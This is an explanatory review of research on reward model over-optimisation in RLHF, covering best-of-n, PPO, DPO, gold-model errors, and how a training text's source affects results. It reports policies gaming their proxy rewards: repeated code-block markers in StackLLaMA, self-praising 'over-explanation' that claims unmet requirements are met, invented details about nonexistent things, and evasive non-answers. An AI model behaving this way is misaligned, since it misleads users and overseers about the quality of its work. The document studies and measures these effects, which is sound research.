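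The study used a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters as the policy and proxy reward models with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm, trained on human preferences. The policy answered each of 46,000 instructions twice, the gold model labelled the pairs, and the team then reversed 25% of the labels. They ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats, and PPO for 3,000 steps. The best-of-n evaluation alone took about 700 hours on A100 GPUs.

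The policy and the proxies were first trained to imitate demonstrations written by one of OpenAI's language models, so this replication lacked even the human-written demonstrations used in the original. As in the original, the gold reward rose and then fell, and smaller proxies and smaller datasets gave worse results. The decline was also visible in the text. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained with PPO against a single proxy named the right one, then said four times that it was a popular destination for travellers from around the world.

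Annotator disagreement therefore doesn't make the pattern disappear. In fact, Coste and colleagues found best-of-n over-optimisation hard to observe without such noise at the values of n they could feasibly run. They compared their curves with the originals by eye, so the replication supports the general shape but doesn't test the two formulas.

Reversing labels at random is also a crude imitation of human disagreement. People disagree most when two responses are nearly equal, but here labels were just as likely to be reversed when one response was clearly better. A proxy that fits such labels perfectly would give every better response a 75% chance of winning, which corresponds to a score difference of 1.1 points, regardless of the real difference.

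Averaging over several proxies can also hide differences between them. Coste and colleagues trained five proxies on identical data, changing only the random seed. The proxy with the highest loss on held-out pairs showed no best-of-n over-optimisation, while others with lower losses did over-optimise. This result counts against the idea that proxies with equal loss are equally robust, for which Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence.

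### Methods that train no separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model and train the policy directly on preference pairs. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It starts from the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective. Solving that for the score gives

r(response) = β·log(π(response) / π₀(response)) + a constant for the prompt.

The constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Putting this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss gives a loss that contains only the policy's own probabilities:

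loss = −log σ(β·log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − β·log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))).

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether over-optimisation also occurs with these algorithms. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, that replace DPO's −log σ with other functions. They tried seven values of β for each method and size. A lower β lets the policy move further from its starting point. Their gold reward was the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the human-written one in the dataset.

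All three methods showed the usual rise and then fall in win rates as KL divergence grew. Policies with a low β did best after about a quarter of the training data and then got worse. They were still on their first pass through the data, so repeated exposure to the same pairs can't explain the decline. The 1-billion-parameter model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO hardly did so. Correcting for length changed the curve but didn't remove the fall, which suggests that the policies were exploiting more than length.

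The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The rise and then fall in win rate is easier to reproduce than the exact form of either curve.

GPT-4 was comparing machine-written responses with human-written ones here, so any bias it has toward machine-written text affects the win rates. A constant bias would raise the whole curve and leave the peak in the same place. If GPT-4 favours a writing habit that becomes more common during training, the measured peak could come later than the real one.

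These methods have no separate proxy reward to monitor. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the fall to preference pairs not fully determining the policy. For example, a prompt might have three possible responses, equally likely at the start, and two comparisons, in which the first response beat the second once and lost to it once. The loss is lowest when the first two responses are equally probable. A policy can meet this condition by giving them 50% each, or by giving them 1% each and 98% to the third response, which nobody has judged.

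The same algebra leaves the score offset undetermined when a dataset has no mixed pairs. In an ordinary reward model, this shifts some scores, but in DPO the scores are the policy's own probabilities, so a shift can move probability directly to responses that appear in no comparison. Rafailov and colleagues observed this in a small artificial example. It is less certain that it explains the decline in their summaries.

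### When the gold model is wrong too

The main objection to most of this evidence is that a gold model isn't a person. It was itself fitted to human judgements and has errors of its own, and the proxy learns from its labels. If the gold model gives extra points for confident-sounding answers, its labels will teach the proxy to do the same. The policy will then become more confident, both scores will rise, and the plot will show an improvement that people might not see. In general,

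gold gain = gain in human preference + gain in the gold model's error.

In the worked best-of-n example, suppose the gold model's errors add 0.2 points for each unit of d. The gain by human standards is then d(0.8 − 0.25d), which peaks at n of about 34 instead of 147, with a gain of 0.64 instead of 1.00. An experimenter relying on the gold model would stop too late and overestimate the benefit. The gold model also scores unfamiliar text as the policy moves, and it may instead give responses that people would like too low a score.

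Gao and colleagues print an example that shows how unreliable a gold score can be. The prompt is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 samples was the right answer, "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, and the gold model rightly scored it lower, at −0.34. But the best of 30,000, an account of potholes as a structural vulnerability, scored 0.55, higher than the right answer. Few people would make that mistake, though a single question proves little about the average curve.

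Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out a second source of over-optimisation, the mismatch between the labels and what people want, and that reward models' errors may be too strongly correlated for the results to carry over to real training. Using a panel of reward models as the gold standard would help only where their errors differ. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports that errors shared by all the members remain when their scores are combined, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that extra judges add little information when their errors are correlated.

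The best check is to use people throughout, as Dubois and colleagues did in one of three versions of an experiment. In that version, crowdworkers labelled the training pairs and judged the resulting policies. The second version replaced the crowdworkers with a pool of 13 simulated annotators, built from different language models and prompts, and reversed a quarter of the training labels at random. The third used GPT-4 with a single prompt as both labeller and judge. In each version, the researchers optimised a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model against a reward model trained on that version's labels, using PPO, best-of-n and expert iteration, which fine-tunes the policy on best-of-n's selections.

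With human labels and human judges, win rates rose and then fell as the proxy reward increased. The pool of simulated annotators reproduced this pattern. With GPT-4 alone, win rates did not decline, and best-of-n with 1,024 samples looked much better than PPO. With human judges, PPO did better, winning 55% of comparisons against the reference model, while best-of-n won 51%.

GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three human annotators about as often as another person did (65% against 66%), so its failure did not come from judging individual pairs worse. It differed from people in being more consistent. Dubois and colleagues measured how often a single judgement departed from the majority of three others of the same kind, and found rates of 0.35 for people, 0.43 for the noisy simulated annotators and 0.10 for GPT-4. They suggest that inconsistent labels make a worse reward model, which a policy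 can exploit sooner.

Coste and colleagues had difficulty finding best-of-n over-optimisation without label noise. Gao and colleagues found it with noiseless labels, but they went up to 60,000 samples and used proxy reward models as small as 3 million parameters. Cleaner labels probably delay the peak in the gold score, possibly beyond the range of an experiment. A flat or rising gold curve may only mean that the experiment did not optimise far enough.

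The human version of the experiment confirms that over-optimisation isn't an artefact of model-based gold rewards, but not that the fitted coefficients are right or that a gold model places the peak where people would. Crowdworkers' choices are also an imperfect measure of quality, since Dubois and colleagues found that theirs preferred longer answers. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) uses repeated human ratings of the same responses instead of a gold model, but only for small KL divergences, where a policy has barely moved from its starting point.

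## What have language models learned when trained against open reward models?

A curve of gold reward shows when a policy stops improving, but not how it keeps raising its training score. Researchers who read the responses have found policies that repeatedly print code-block markers, and others that tell users how to look up a fact instead of stating it. These behaviours differ between reward models. A fixed bonus for machine-written text can't produce them, because the policy gets that bonus for every response.

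### OpenAssistant's own runs

In 2023 OpenAssistant trained several language models with PPO against its own reward models. Kilcher and colleagues added a KL penalty at every token to keep training stable and limit over-optimisation. OpenAssistant says it trained a 12-billion-parameter Pythia policy against a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia reward model, but reports no results for that policy.

OpenAssistant released a 30-billion-parameter policy built on Meta's LLaMA and trained for 7,000 steps. Kilcher and colleagues tested another version, trained for 5,000 steps, alongside a LLaMA model of the same size that had only supervised fine-tuning.

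| Test | Supervised fine-tuning only | With reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of seven language-understanding tests | 68.03 | 68.51 |
| Rating from comparisons judged by language models | 979 | 1068 |
| OpenAI Evals | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Under Chatbot Arena's rating formula, a lead of 89 points means winning about 63% of comparisons. But the judges here were language models, which may favour the same layout and tone that raise reward model scores. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a fall from 20% to 15% is about eight problems, which could be due to chance.

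Over-optimisation could explain why judges' ratings improved but performance on tasks with checkable answers did not. Training could also have improved the style of the policy's responses without changing its programming ability. Distinguishing between these explanations would require measurements of proxy reward and quality at several stages of training, but the paper reports only one stage. It also doesn't name the reward model used for the LLaMA run.

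Kilcher and colleagues partly blame their uneven gains on the human-written replies in the reward models' training data, a difference from InstructGPT. Another difference is that people judged InstructGPT's responses, whereas these results come from automated tests. Many users told the project that the policies trained with reinforcement learning followed instructions more closely, an improvement that automated tests could miss.

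### Code marks in StackLLaMA

In April 2023 Hugging Face published StackLLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained to answer questions from Stack Exchange. Its reward model trained only on answers written by forum users. The team gave each answer a value of log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to a whole number, plus 1 if the person who asked had accepted it. An accepted answer with seven upvotes had a value of 4. In each pair, the answer with the higher value counted as chosen. After training on 100,000 pairs, the reward model ordered 67% of held-out pairs correctly.

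During some PPO runs the reward suddenly jumped, and the responses turned out to be mostly repeated triple backticks, the marks that open and close a code block in Markdown. Stack Exchange answers with code usually rank higher than answers without it, so the reward model had learned to score the marks highly, even with no code between them. Presumably nobody had ever posted an answer made up of such marks, so no training pair taught the reward model to score one low.

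The form of this exploit depended on the team's decision to convert the forum's answers from HTML to Markdown to make the policy's output easier to read. Without the conversion, a policy might have repeated an HTML tag instead.

A constant bonus for machine-written text can't explain the code marks, even though the reward model had no such text in its training pairs. Hugging Face's *Using LLaMA models with TRL*, which documents the same set-up, gives code that subtracts a fixed baseline from every score before PPO uses it. A constant bonus would likewise shift every score by the same amount, so it wouldn't change which policy is best.

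Hugging Face's team saw this exploit "fairly rarely" and expected the KL penalty to generally prevent it. The model's reward levelled off after about 1,000 steps. The team published no independent measure of quality, so their account shows that the exploit occurs, but not how much the finished model improved.

The KL penalty caused trouble of its own. The training software doesn't compute the KL divergence exactly. For each token that the policy generates, it takes

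log(π(token) / π₀(token)),

which is positive on average as long as the tokens are ordinary samples from the policy. Developers sometimes interfere with sampling, for example by forbidding the policy to end its response before a minimum length. The policy's probabilities then no longer match the tokens that come out. Suppose a token generated under such a rule has a probability of 0.001 under the policy and 0.1 under the starting model. The estimate is log(0.01), or −4.6 nats, and subtracting a negative penalty adds to the reward. With β at 0.2, the token earns 0.92 points. PPO pursued these bonuses, which made training unstable. A rise in total reward can thus come from the term meant to restrain the policy, with no change in the reward model's score.

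### Best-of-n on mathematics problems

Mathematics allows a cleaner test because an answer key can replace the gold model. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) ran best-of-n with four open reward models, including OpenAssistant's 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. They generated about 20,000 responses to each problem and drew random subsets to simulate different values of n.

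With OpenAssistant's reward model on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, accuracy rose at first as n grew and then declined, while the average score of the selected responses kept rising. Since the grading used no second reward model, the decline can't be an artefact of a faulty gold model.

The next table shows the change in accuracy, compared with ordinary sampling, for Microsoft's small model Phi-3-Mini at n = 8,192, or about 8 nats. The researchers used the mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. MATH is a set of harder problems.

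| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAssistant, 1.4B | −5.61% ± 1.13 | −5.61% ± 5.50 | +3.32% ± 3.98 |
| Gemma-based, 2B | +4.10% ± 1.08 | +7.57% ± 6.05 | +15.36% ± 4.27 |
| Llama-based, 3B | +12.12% ± 0.95 | +25.41% ± 6.10 | +41.74% ± 4.35 |
| ArmoRM, 7B | +13.12% ± 0.96 | +16.20% ± 6.42 | +21.72% ± 4.19 |

Only OpenAssistant's reward model made Phi-3-Mini worse than it would have been with no selection. The GSM8K result is solid, but the margins of error on the other two tests are about as large as the changes. The reward model's size can't fully explain the result, since the 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the 7-billion-parameter one on two of the three tests. OpenAssistant's preference data came mostly from forum comments and chat and probably contained little mathematics. The other three reward models may also be susceptible to over-optimisation,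 since a result at one value of n shows only that any decline had not yet cancelled their gains.

A decline after an initial rise can occur even when the reward model is wrong on very few responses. Suppose a reward model ranks solutions perfectly, except that one response in 1,000 is a wrong solution that it scores above every correct one. This reward model would look excellent when tested on ordinary responses. With n = 16, the chance that the samples include one of these wrong solutions is 1.6%, so best-of-n helps. With n = 8,192, the chance is 99.97%, and best-of-n nearly always returns a wrong solution.

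Huang and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every method of selection. For some problems and reward models, the selected response must fall short of the best achievable reward by at least

¼ · √(C · ε²),

where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the language model's ordinary responses and C measures how rare good responses are. If one response in 16 is correct, C is 16. With ε² at 0.01, the shortfall is at least 0.1, on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1. The rarer the good responses, the more damage the same average error can do, because selecting them means relying on the reward model where few ordinary samples test it.

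### Over-explanation in creative writing

In creative writing, which has no answer key, policies have learned to praise their own work. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls one such habit over-explanation. After training against a scalar reward model, a policy often ends a piece with a long justification of how perfectly it meets the user's requirements, even when it doesn't. The habit plausibly begins as something useful, since a short note on how a draft follows the instructions can help the user.

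Jia and colleagues at Alibaba used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to write, without supervised fine-tuning first. One run used a scalar reward model. Another used a language model that reads two responses, writes a critique and scores each from 0 to 10. In the second run, a response earned +1 if it beat another randomly chosen response from the model being trained to the same prompt, and −1 otherwise. The researchers report steadier improvement and much less exploitation with the pairwise judge.

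The two runs used different training algorithms as well as different judges, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the judge. The published curves come from an evaluation reward model, which could share errors with either training judge.

### Two proxies with equal accuracy

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the choice of reward model shapes a policy's habits. In economics, "rent" is income that doesn't come from producing anything of value. The paper uses the word for proxy reward without a matching amount of gold reward.

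The experiment used three small language models: Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2 (1 billion each). All three had supervised fine-tuning on the same kind of conversations, and each then wrote two responses to each of 20,000 prompts. The gold reward was the average of the standardised scores from two Skywork-Reward-V2 models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama. The team formed pairs from the six responses to each prompt and dropped those with nearly equal gold rewards. This left 111,515 pairs for training proxies, all written and labelled by machines.

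Trained on 20,000 pairs each, the Qwen proxy ordered 86.6% of held-out pairs correctly, and the Llama and OLMo proxies about 79%. This gap in accuracy could have hidden any difference between model families, so Wang and colleagues trained a weaker Qwen proxy on only 3,000 pairs. For reinforcement learning, they chose a Qwen proxy and a Llama proxy that were both 79.8% accurate.

They trained a Qwen policy and a Llama policy against each of these two proxies, three times per combination. They used OLMo only for best-of-n. Each run had 600 steps, with 64 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt. The algorithm, RLOO, compares each response's score with the average of the other seven, so any constant the proxy adds to all eight scores cancels out.

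Wang and colleagues measured the share of the proxy's gain that gold reward doesn't back:

unbacked share = 1 − (gain in gold reward / gain in proxy reward),

with both rewards in standard deviations. If the proxy reward rises by 2 and the gold reward by 1.2, the share is 40%. A share above 100% would mean that gold reward had fallen below its starting level.

| Policy | Proxy | Unbacked share after 600 steps | Average length after training (tokens, from about 220) | Part of the unbacked reward due to formatting | Part associated with length |
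| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 420 | 35% | 22% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 847 | at most 4% | 30% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 308 | 8% | 14% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 553 | at most 4% | 22% |

Some of the unbacked share would arise even if the policies did not exploit the proxies. The two proxies' scores correlated at about 0.71 with the gold reward. If both rewards followed bell curves and that relation held throughout, a rise of one standard deviation in proxy reward would come with a rise of 0.71 standard deviations in gold reward, and the unbacked share would be 29%. The Qwen policies ended 12 to 14 percentage points above 29%, and the Llama policies more than 30 points above it. The 29% is only a rough baseline, since the share in one run rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% by the end. Wang and colleagues attribute the Llama policies' higher shares to a weaker starting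 model, from which training had less real quality to gain.

Gold reward levelled off but didn't collapse. In the first run of the Qwen policy against the Qwen proxy, it peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat, and no combination fell more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. The team attributes this to the KL penalty. By the last step, the policies had moved between 112 and 261 nats from their starting models. At the β used, 0.005, the penalty subtracts between 0.56 and 1.3 points from the reward, which is substantial because rewards are measured in standard deviations. An exploratory run with a β of 0.001 lost 0.067 standard deviations, while runs with stronger penalties lost at most 0.007. These are single runs, so they support the team's explanation but don't confirm it.

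Because gold models can also be wrong, two Gemma 4 models from a different family compared responses from before and after training. When the policy and proxy were both Qwen models, the Gemma models chose the trained policy's responses 66.6% of the time. By this measure the policy had improved, even though the gold models did not support about two fifths of its proxy gain.

To find out which features produced the unbacked reward, Wang and colleagues used programs to remove one feature at a time from the responses, leaving the remaining text unchanged, and then scored the responses again. At step 100 of the runs with a Qwen policy and a Qwen proxy, removing the formatting lowered the gold reward more than the proxy reward, so the proxy reward for formatting was backed by gold reward. By step 600, formatting accounted for 35% of the unbacked reward. Best-of-n showed no such effect, because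 it can only select among responses that the starting model already produces, whereas reinforcement learning can make a feature far more common.

Training against the Llama proxy produced longer responses with more lists of external resources. No combination of the features that the programs removed, including formatting and length, accounted for more than about half of the unbacked reward. Self-praise was rare, unlike in the creative writing that Jia and colleagues describe, and no response addressed the grader.

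Formatting also increased in full-sized public models. Wang and colleagues tested successive versions of Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The proportion of responses with formatting rose by 15 to 24 percentage points when developers applied DPO, then stayed flat during the final training stage, which rewarded only checkable answers.

### Inventing facts and avoiding questions

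The two proxies differed more on questions about facts. One probe had 300 factual questions with known answers. Another asked about 300 studies, laws, novels, prizes, towns and companies that don't exist. One question, for example, asked about the provisions of an imaginary seed law. An honest response to these would be that the model can't verify the item. A Gemma 4 model labelled the responses, and a manual check of 50 labels found one borderline case.

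| Policy | Proxy | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | before reinforcement learning | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Llama | before reinforcement learning | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama | 2% | 98% | 30% |

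The policies trained against the Qwen proxy invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, but they had already done so in most cases before reinforcement learning. Training raised the rate by 14 points for the Qwen policy and 5 for the Llama policy. The Llama proxy changed behaviour much more. Policies trained against it stopped answering most factual questions and typically explained how to look up the answer instead. They also invented details far less often, but this was hardly an improvement when a policy answered only 2% of simple questions correctly.

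The scores explain much of this. Before reinforcement learning, the Qwen proxy scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above an admission of uncertainty, while gold reward was 0.80 to 1.12 standard deviations higher for the admission. The proxies had trained on labels from the gold models but hadn't learned to penalise invention, perhaps because a network with 1 or 2 billion parameters can't distinguish real laws and novels from invented ones.

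The Llama proxy's scores match the results of training less closely. It scored invented details and honest uncertainty equally in the Qwen policy's initial responses, but scored invented details about 0.56 standard deviations higher in the Llama policy's. Yet the Llama policy went from inventing details 95% of the time to 30% after training. Vague advice on where to look presumably scored higher than either, so comparing only invented details with honest uncertainty couldn't predict what the policy would learn.

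The gold reward may also understate the harm. In their search for reward model biases, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found that a Skywork-Reward-V2 model scored answers about imaginary events higher when they contained more invented detail. Both findings can be true if these models score an honest admission highest and, among answers that accept a false premise, favour the more elaborate ones. The gold reward would then not fall when a policy moved from brief inventions to long ones.

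When a user suggested a wrong answer, the policies often adopted it, a known fault that training left almost unchanged. The rate stayed within 9 percentage points of the starting models. Responses that adopted the wrong answer had much lower gold rewards than those that didn't, but the proxies scored both about equally, so training did not reward the policies for agreeing more.

The comparison shows that two reward models with the same accuracy on held-out pairs can push a policy towards nearly opposite behaviour. It does not show that Qwen reward models in general encourage invention and Llama reward models encourage evasion, because all the reinforcement learning used one proxy from each family. The three runs per combination varied the policy's training but not the proxy, so another Llama proxy might favour something else. The two proxies had also trained on different amounts of data,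 which was how the team equalised their accuracy.

In further runs, the gold reward replaced the proxy reward on a random fifth of responses, and there was a small penalty for unsupported reward. Together, these changes raised the rate at which judges preferred the trained policy from 66.6% to 71.4%.

### Scoring text from the same model family

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a policy gains an advantage when the reward model comes from its own family. This could happen if the reward model adds a fixed amount to the scores of its family's responses, or if the shared base model gives both networks the same weaknesses, which would let the policy raise its score faster without improving.

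Each of the three starting models generated 256 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and proxies from all three families scored them. Relative to gold reward, proxies scored responses from their own family 0.11 to 0.14 standard deviations higher than proxies from other families did. The result held with either gold model alone. Part of it arose because proxies overrated text to which their own base model assigned a high probability. After the team controlled for gold reward, the effect was 0.11 for Llama and slightly negative for OLMo, so it did not hold for all three families.

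Selection hardly changed the premium as n rose from 1 to 256. The unbacked share, which measures gains regardless of the starting level, differed by at most 2.7 percentage points between same-family and cross-family combinations. It varied far more with the amount of training data. At n = 64, it averaged 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 pairs, 25% for those trained on 20,000 and 17% for those trained on 80,000.

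The policies had a chance to learn a shared weakness during reinforcement learning. The unbacked shares at a KL divergence of 4 nats were as follows.

| | Qwen proxy | Llama proxy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen policy | 14% | −14% |
| Llama policy | 45% | 17% |

The negative figure means that gold reward rose more than proxy reward. The two same-family combinations average 15.5%, and so do the two cross-family ones. The shares depend heavily on the policy and on the proxy, but using a policy and proxy from the same family makes no difference on average. The confidence interval extends about 10 points on either side, so a modest effect is still possible. The difference remained small up to 64 nats.

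The premium of about 0.1 standard deviations is therefore a score offset that didn't speed up over-optimisation. Under RLOO, a perfectly even premium could not have done so. If the real premium varied between responses, the effect on training was too small to detect.

Every response in the experiment was machine-written, so the result applies to comparisons of human-written and machine-written text only by analogy. The three families also learned to answer from the same conversations, which probably made their styles more alike than a chatbot's and a forum user's. OpenAssistant's DeBERTa reward model scores human-written and machine-written texts roughly 0.8 to 2.1 standard deviations apart, so the bonus could be more uneven between them.

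## Does the source of the training text decide how soon over-optimisation sets in?

A reward model should be most accurate on text that resembles its training text. If so, a reward model trained on text written by people or by an older language model should fail sooner when it scores a new policy's responses, and gold reward should peak at a smaller KL divergence.

This hypothesis covers three ways in which the text a reward model scores can differ from the text it was trained on. A reward model trained on human-written forum answers may be used to score a chatbot's answers, and one trained on one language model's responses may be used to score another's. Even if a reward model is trained on the policy's own responses, later responses will differ from those because training changes the policy. The best evidence concerns this third difference. There is no direct evidence on the change from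 human-written to machine-written text.

### Why distance from the training text could matter

In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue formally that, with unlimited pairs from the starting policy, training finds the network weights that work best for that policy's responses. Unless the network can reproduce people's preferences exactly, different weights would work best for a later policy's responses, so more pairs from the starting policy can't remove the resulting error.

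For example, suppose an answer's quality depends only on its length and equals 4x − x², where x is the length in hundreds of words. The best length is 200 words. Suppose also that the reward model can only add a fixed number of points per hundred words. The best-fitting number is 4 minus twice the average length in the training pairs, measured in hundreds of words, so it is 2 points for pairs averaging 100 words and 1 point for pairs averaging 150.

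Suppose a policy's answers average 150 words, with a standard deviation of 50, and β is 0.5. Training against a reward model fitted to those answers raises the average to 200 words, the best length. Training against one fitted to an older model's 100-word answers raises it to 250 words, which is no better than 150. If the developer collects new pairs from the 250-word policy, the refitted reward model subtracts a point for each additional hundred words. Further training, with the KL penalty now measured from the 250-word policy, brings the average back to 200.

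Given enough data, a reward model that could represent the true curve would not have this problem, so larger reward models should depend less on the source of their training pairs. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes how NVIDIA trained a series of reasoning models, reports that larger reward models, such as one with 72 billion parameters, handled unfamiliar responses from the policy better.

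Size can't help if no set of scores fits people's choices, as when they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The best-fitting scores then depend on how often each pair occurs in the data, and therefore on which policy wrote the responses. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out this dependence and proposes a model that compares two responses and predicts which one people will prefer. In the ideal case, its predictions don't depend on where the training pairs came from, but with limited data they still might.

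### Changes during a training run

Developers have long dealt with a changing policy by collecting new response pairs. For its Llama 2 chat models, released in 2023, Meta gathered human comparisons in weekly batches and retrained its reward models as the chat model improved. Meta reasoned that a reward model quickly loses accuracy if it isn't trained on the newer model's responses. The new batches also enlarged the training set, so it is unclear how much of the improvement from round to round came from using newer responses.

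Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied repeated rounds of RLHF with a gold model in place of human labellers. Their policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, and most of their proxy reward models had 70 million. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, and the 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the pairs. The team then trained a new proxy and ran PPO against it for 6,000 steps. They repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

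In the first round, gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. In the fourth round, it stayed positive at that divergence no matter how the team combined the pairs from different rounds. The gains shrank after the third round, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

One configuration comes close to isolating the source of the text because it used only the newest 1,000 pairs to train each proxy. The number of pairs stayed fixed while the policy that wrote them changed. The fourth-round proxy was still much more resistant to over-optimisation than the first. The policy restarted from the same supervised fine-tuned model every round, so the first-round pairs were the closest match to the policy at the start of training. The later pairs probably helped because they contained the kind of text that optimisation produces, including responses that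 had exploited earlier proxies.

An equally large sample drawn from all the rounds did slightly better than the newest pairs alone. Keeping every pair did best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. The extra data may explain that advantage, since Gao and colleagues found that proxies learned little from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A new reward model didn't always repair a damaged policy. When each round continued from the previous policy instead of restarting, the average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

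Ackermann and colleagues tried to adapt the reward model without new responses or labels. They retrained it on the original pairs, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write:

weight = [π(chosen) · π(rejected)] / [π₀(chosen) · π₀(rejected)].

In a test on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy, a gold model rated the policy's summaries above the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary PPO and 73.6% after three stages of training with reweighted pairs.

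The weights may explain only a small part of this gain. The team also measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. In separate single runs, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The weights were also nearly equal, because the team raised them to the power of 0.001 to limit noise. A pair that had become e^100 times as probable would count at most about 11% more. A toy problem, in which the team used the full weights, gives clearer support for reweighting. A tiny reward model became less accurate as the policy changed, and true reward began to fall. Retraining the reward model on reweighted data let the policy continue to a nearly optimal solution.

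*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes R2M, a method that updates the reward model at every training step. R2M also gives the reward model the policy's hidden states, which are the numbers inside the policy network as it processes a response. After each policy update, R2M trains a small part of the reward model, using the highest-scoring response to each prompt as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. The table gives win rates for policies trained with the RLOO algorithm. AlpacaEval 2 is a chat benchmark with a language model as judge.

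| Reward model during training | AlpacaEval 2, Qwen2.5 3B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3 8B | Reddit summaries, Pythia 2.8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed | 26.0% | 30.2% | 75.3% |
| Final layer updated, no hidden states | 27.0% | 31.8% | 66.9% |
| R2M | 31.2% | 38.2% | 81.6% |

R2M gained 5.2 to 8.0 points over a fixed reward model, but updating the reward model without the hidden states gained at most 1.6 points and made the summaries worse. Most of the benefit therefore depends on the hidden states. R2M's accuracy on a fixed set of test pairs also rose, from 72.3% to between 77.4% and 78.6%, so it may simply be a better reward model, whether or not the policy has changed.

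R2M adds no new judgements of quality. If a response that exploits the reward model earns the highest score, the update marks it as chosen and may strengthen the error. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other can develop the same blind spots. Huang and colleagues report final win rates but no curve of gold reward, so their results don't show whether R2M delays the peak. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) also updates its reward model at every iteration, because that model scores written critiques and the critiques change during training.

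A reward can stay accurate as the policy changes. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a language model estimates the probability that an answer is correct, and that probability is the reward. None of the policy's answers were used to calibrate the model. Over 100 training steps and 25,600 answers, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true share of correct answers, with no sign of a drift towards overestimation. The run was short and the answers were checkable, so the result may not extend to open-ended writing.

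### From one language model to another

The closest controlled comparison of two sources is in an appendix to *Chasing the Tail*, a paper on grading responses with rubrics. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model on pairs of responses written by the policy's starting model, Qwen3-8B-Base, and another on pairs written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model. They kept the prompts, the labeller (GPT-4.1), the reward model's base and the reinforcement learning settings the same. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained policies' answers to medical questions with those of a stronger Qwen model.

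| Source of the pairs | Win rate | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy's starting model | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Both | 30.7% | 0.303 |

Training on the policy's own pairs gave a win rate 4.4 points higher than training on Gemini's. With 1,000 test prompts, the standard error of that difference is about 1.9 points, not counting variation between training runs. Using both sources gave the highest win rate, but it doubled the number of pairs and did not improve results on HealthBench, which grades answers against criteria written by experts.

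The two sets differ in more than authorship. Both responses in a Gemini pair are usually good, so the reward model trains on few of the mistakes that a weaker policy makes. The paper also gives only final results for these policies, which don't show whether gold reward peaked earlier with Gemini's pairs or was lower throughout.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) found a large effect from a different kind of mismatch, between the reward model and the policy. It ran PPO on one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with 17 reward models. Results dropped when the reward model came from a different starting model than the policy, or when the two were trained on different prompts. Some reward models with top benchmark scores hardly improved the policy. But benchmark scores predicted results well for best-of-n on 16 responses, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models. Best-of-n leaves the language model unchanged,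 so the reward model has less unfamiliar text to score.

The PPO runs don't isolate the effect of who wrote the training pairs, because the reward models differed in starting model, training data and training settings. For each reward model, the developers also reported the best checkpoint, which hides any later decline. *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, which tracked gold reward during training, found no advantage on average from using a policy and a reward model from the same family.

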